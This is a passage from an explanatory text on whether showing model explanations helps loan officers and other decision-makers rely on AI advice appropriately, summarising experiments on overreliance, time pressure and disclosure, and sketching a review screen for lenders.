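The calculation also counts only the lender's own money. If a fault occurs every two years and takes six weeks longer to find in the black box, the black box wrongly refuses an additional 600 good applicants in an average year. The lender has counted €100 in lost profit for each of them but nothing for the harm to the applicant. If it valued that harm at €67 per person, the black box's advantage would disappear. A wrongly refused loan can easily cost someone more than that, so on these figures the lender should choose the readable model.

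## Showing explanations to users so that they trust the right answers

The lender estimated how much faster loan officers would review a readable model's decisions, but not whether they would review them better. An explanation can match the model's computation exactly and still lead an officer to follow bad advice. A company has to study the decisions people make with an explanation to find out whether it helps.

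### Trust and reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A loan officer may think highly of a model and still overrule it, or distrust it and follow it anyway because forty applications are waiting. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

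The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. More trust or reliance is therefore not always better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Nearly half of them only checked whether people's final decisions matched correct advice and departed from wrong advice, which doesn't show whether the advice influenced those decisions. If an officer had already decided to approve an application and the model then correctly recommends approval, the decision counts as appropriate reliance even though the advice didn't change it.

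Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter method in 2023. Each person decides alone, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. Researchers look only at the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and compute two rates:

switching to correct advice = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

holding firm against wrong advice = own answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

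The technical names are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

### A net gain of one decision

Suppose a lender's officers disagree with the model on 60 applications. The model is right on 40 of them and the officers are right on the other 20. The lender shows officers the model's answers for these applications with and without an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
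|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 30 of 40 (75%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Followed the model | 42 of 60 (70%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Right in the end | 38 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

The officers clearly rely more on the advice, but they gain four correct decisions and lose three. If following wrong advice costs the lender over a third more than switching to a correct decision saves, the explanation does more harm than good.

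An officer who always followed the model would have been right on 40 of the 60, better than either result in the table. When a model is right in most disagreements, anything that makes people follow it more often tends to improve their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong. A good explanation should therefore raise one of the two rates without lowering the other.

Experiments have found the pattern in this example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with example cases switched to correct advice more often than those who saw which input variables had mattered. But they stuck with their own answer when the advice was wrong less often than participants who saw no explanation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who trusted the AI more were better at switching to correct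 advice but worse at resisting wrong advice.

### What explanations did to decisions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how much the wording of an explanation matters. They gave each of 320 people 20 short profiles, either of students or of adults. GPT-4o had predicted whether each student would pass a course or whether each adult earned more than a certain income. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

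The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. They raised reliance, but only the neutral ones increased it significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. The most persuasive texts had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. When the researchers separated correct predictions from wrong ones, they found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs to be repeated before anyone treats the pattern as established.

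*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a small benefit from explanations. The 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a change that could easily be chance. The odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, but participants were no better at telling good advice from bad. The most accurate group was right 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by always following the AI.

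Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite one in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. In another, covering 106 experiments, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that their intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it got worse, and six reported no clear effect.

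These results may not apply to a lender's own staff. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices, mostly recruited online, and about half of the studies listed this as a limitation. A loan officer knows more about credit than these participants knew about their tasks, and faces the consequences of a bad decision.

### When people check

Explanations can reduce overreliance (following wrong advice) when they make the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. When the task was hard, participants used the explanations and followed wrong advice less often than those who saw only predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, participants used them less and overreliance rose. A bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The paper concludes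 that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

A loan officer who is given the explanation "debts too high" has to go through the whole file to check it. If the model instead lists the three debts it counted, each with a link to the relevant line of a bank statement, the officer can check them in seconds and may notice that one was paid off last month.

People often skip explanations when they see no need to check the AI's answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose first, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. Some received no explanation. The others saw coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a text that showed how much each fact about the student had counted towards the suggestion. One explanation contained a hidden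 instruction to pick the wrong answer, as a test of attention, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI agreed with the participant's first choice whenever this test appeared, so participants had little reason to read the explanation.

The format of the explanation greatly affected how long people took to make the final decision. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. Part of the extra time was spent reading, and it did not clearly help people judge the advice. Overall, participants switched to correct advice 48% of the time and to wrong advice 34% of the time. Those with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched about equally often whether the AI was right (77%) or wrong (73%). Participants with experience were more discerning, switching 51% of the time when it was right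 and 37% when it was wrong. The researchers had designed the study for another purpose and analysed these patterns afterwards, so the figures for small groups are rough.

Spillner and colleagues also found that the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. Asking people to decide first may therefore make them resist good advice as well as bad. Experiments that record a first decision may also underestimate how readily people follow advice in products that don't ask for one.

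*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people check more carefully when more is at stake. The 52 participants in the analysis diagnosed an invented bone disease in 40 images of virtual creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and participants expected to lose part of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, the bonus was £1.50 and the threshold was 75%.

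With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the wrong advice. Its median rate of resisting wrong advice was 33%, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first diagnosis, but only when stakes were low. The two groups reported similar trust in the AI, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

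This seems to contradict the 2022 finding that bonuses reduce overreliance. The results may differ because Johnson's participants received no explanations. Johnson suggests that they found it hard to verify their own judgement on such a complex task and deferred to the AI under pressure. If so, motivation helps only when people can check the answer.

### Decisions made in a hurry

Many people who use a model's advice have little time. In a 2024 experiment, Swaroop and colleagues asked non-experts to choose medications, sometimes under time pressure. Under pressure, participants answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision than when they saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. Asking users to decide before they see the recommendation is therefore a safeguard, but it takes them longer.

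*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises that experiment and reports a new one with medical professionals. The researchers played reports of 12 simulated trauma cases to 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other care providers. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and a countdown then gave participants 30 more seconds to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a screen collected the important findings as the report went on. In the rest, when the report ended, the screen also showed risk predictions and recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

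The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with AI findings and recommendations as without AI. Findings alone did not significantly improve the odds, but the two kinds of support also did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not establish that adding recommendations helped.

The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared. Across all decisions that came with a recommendation, answers settled before the end of the report were correct 64% of the time, compared with 55% to 56% for the other decisions, even though no recommendation had yet appeared. Only a little of this gap arises because people who later corrected a wrong answer do not count as having settled early.

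The professionals who did see a recommendation rarely changed their minds. They kept a right answer despite a wrong recommendation in 29 of 31 cases, but switched from a wrong answer to a correct recommendation in only 15 of 66, so their main problem was ignoring good advice. Some still found disagreement useful, and one emergency doctor wrote that "it forces me to stop and think".

Pathologists in another experiment relied on an AI more when they were in a hurry. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate and visual explanations. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

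reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI's estimate|)

Someone who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

With the AI, the typical error in participants' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it often matters which side of that threshold an estimate falls on. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), a participant was on the correct side when working alone but on the wrong side with the AI, whose estimate was also on the wrong side. Only 29 assessments moved from the wrong side to the correct one with a correct AI estimate. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good.

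The countdown did not make these harmful reversals more common, but their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That comparison is based on 19 cases in each condition. People's estimates also vary from one session to the next, so some of the reversals might have happened without the AI.

The emergency professionals had often made up their minds before the advice arrived, which may explain why they ignored it while the pathologists did not. A designer can choose when to show advice. Showing it early saves time but may lead people to judge the case less independently, while showing it late means many will never use it. Someone with ten seconds to decide won't read a long explanation, so the screen should show only what could change the decision.

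### Does openness build trust?

Companies often justify showing explanations by saying that openness builds trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, but it means that differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result doesn't show whether people relied on the systems or whether the systems deserved that trust.

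Other things can matter more to users' trust than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the details of the calculation, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had made it.

Openness can also reduce trust. Marusich and colleagues cite three studies in which people trusted a text less when told or reminded that AI had written it. One, by Karinshak and colleagues (2023), looked at pro-vaccination messages. In another, by Böhm and colleagues (2023), people considered the AI less competent but did not value its advice any less.

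Such findings give a company a commercial reason not to disclose its use of AI. But lower trust is a problem only if the system deserves more trust, and a refused applicant who knows that a model was involved has a reason to check the data it used. Banks in Colorado will soon have to disclose their use of AI regardless.

Disclosure alone may not improve decisions. Bo and colleagues (2025) tested warnings and other measures against overreliance on language models. Marusich and colleagues report that permanent disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance in that study. But Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, write that the measures reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Because these accounts of the study differ, a company should test a disclaimer before depending on it.

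### Designs that help people check

The evidence favours giving users something to check over giving them arguments for an answer. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding explanations to a language model's answers made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike, whereas adding sources helped them reject incorrect ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. A source should therefore lead to the exact passage or record, so that the user can see at once whether it supports the answer.

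Stating uncertainty can help too. According to *Is That Clear?*, people rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This is useful only if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, since otherwise it discourages people from following good advice as much as bad. Showing uncertainty as a number has had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues found in 2024 that information about uncertainty improved people's decisions, but Palod and colleagues cite a study in which confidence scores brought trust into line with the AI's accuracy without improving decisions. Before showing confidence scores, a lender should check that about 70% of the recommendations labelled "70% sure" are correct.

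Visible inconsistencies are another warning sign. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But Mishra and colleagues showed that people can misread such signals. Besides the overall advice, half of their participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. Seeing these verdicts raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate of overruling wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

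The separate verdicts changed participants' behaviour only when they agreed, because participants took agreement as proof that the AI was right. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of a right answer and participants lost no accuracy by ignoring disagreement. In a real system, disagreement may well be a sign of error. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and saying what the conflict means. A lender could write: "The letter and the credit record suggest different decisions. In such cases, this model is wrong one time in three."

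Palod and colleagues tried giving people arguments for and against an answer. Their participants had finished high school and judged a language model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were right |
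|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often. Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning persuades people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. People who read the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers but no more wrong ones, and they were right as often as those who saw both sides. Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 7 percentage points between groups of that size. Two-sided arguments beat no explanation by no more than that, so they are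 promising but unproven.

Participants were bad at telling which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the model's full reasoning only 56.5% of the time, although they were slightly better at judging answers with the full reasoning. A company that chooses explanations by user ratings may therefore pick the most persuasive ones rather than those that best help users judge answers.

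The evidence for detail on demand, where users see a short reason first and can click for the rest, is mostly indirect. Spillner's participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice, so a long explanation is wasted in most cases. The interface could open the details automatically when the officer and the model disagree, but the officer would have to record a first decision. In earlier work cited by Spillner and colleagues, this step reduced overreliance, but users liked such designs less.

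There is somewhat better evidence for letting people contest or correct the model. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing people the concepts in a concept bottleneck model made them agree with the model more without making them more accurate. Their agreement matched the model's actual performance only when they could also change the concepts. In another study, people gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision and discussed any conflicts with the system. This improved appropriate reliance more than ordinary explanations did.

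These results suggest a fairly simple screen for lenders. The officer records a first decision, then sees the model's recommendation and the two or three facts that most influenced it, each linked to its source record. The screen also shows how often the model is right in similar cases and warns of conflicts that have predicted errors in the past. The officer can correct a fact and see the new result immediately. The letter to the applicant can list the same facts, with instructions for disputing them.

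The lender still has to test whether this screen works better than the old one, and the most important cases for the test, in which the officer is right at first and the model is wrong, are rare. To detect a fall from 40% to 25% in how often officers keep their answer in these cases, the lender needs about 150 of them per version, which means 3,000 applications per version if they make up 5% of applications. The lender can reduce this number by using past applications with known outcomes and including more of the model's mistakes, but not too many, because officers who notice a lot of errors will stop trusting the model. Mastrianni and colleagues limited wrong recommendations to a quarter for this reason.
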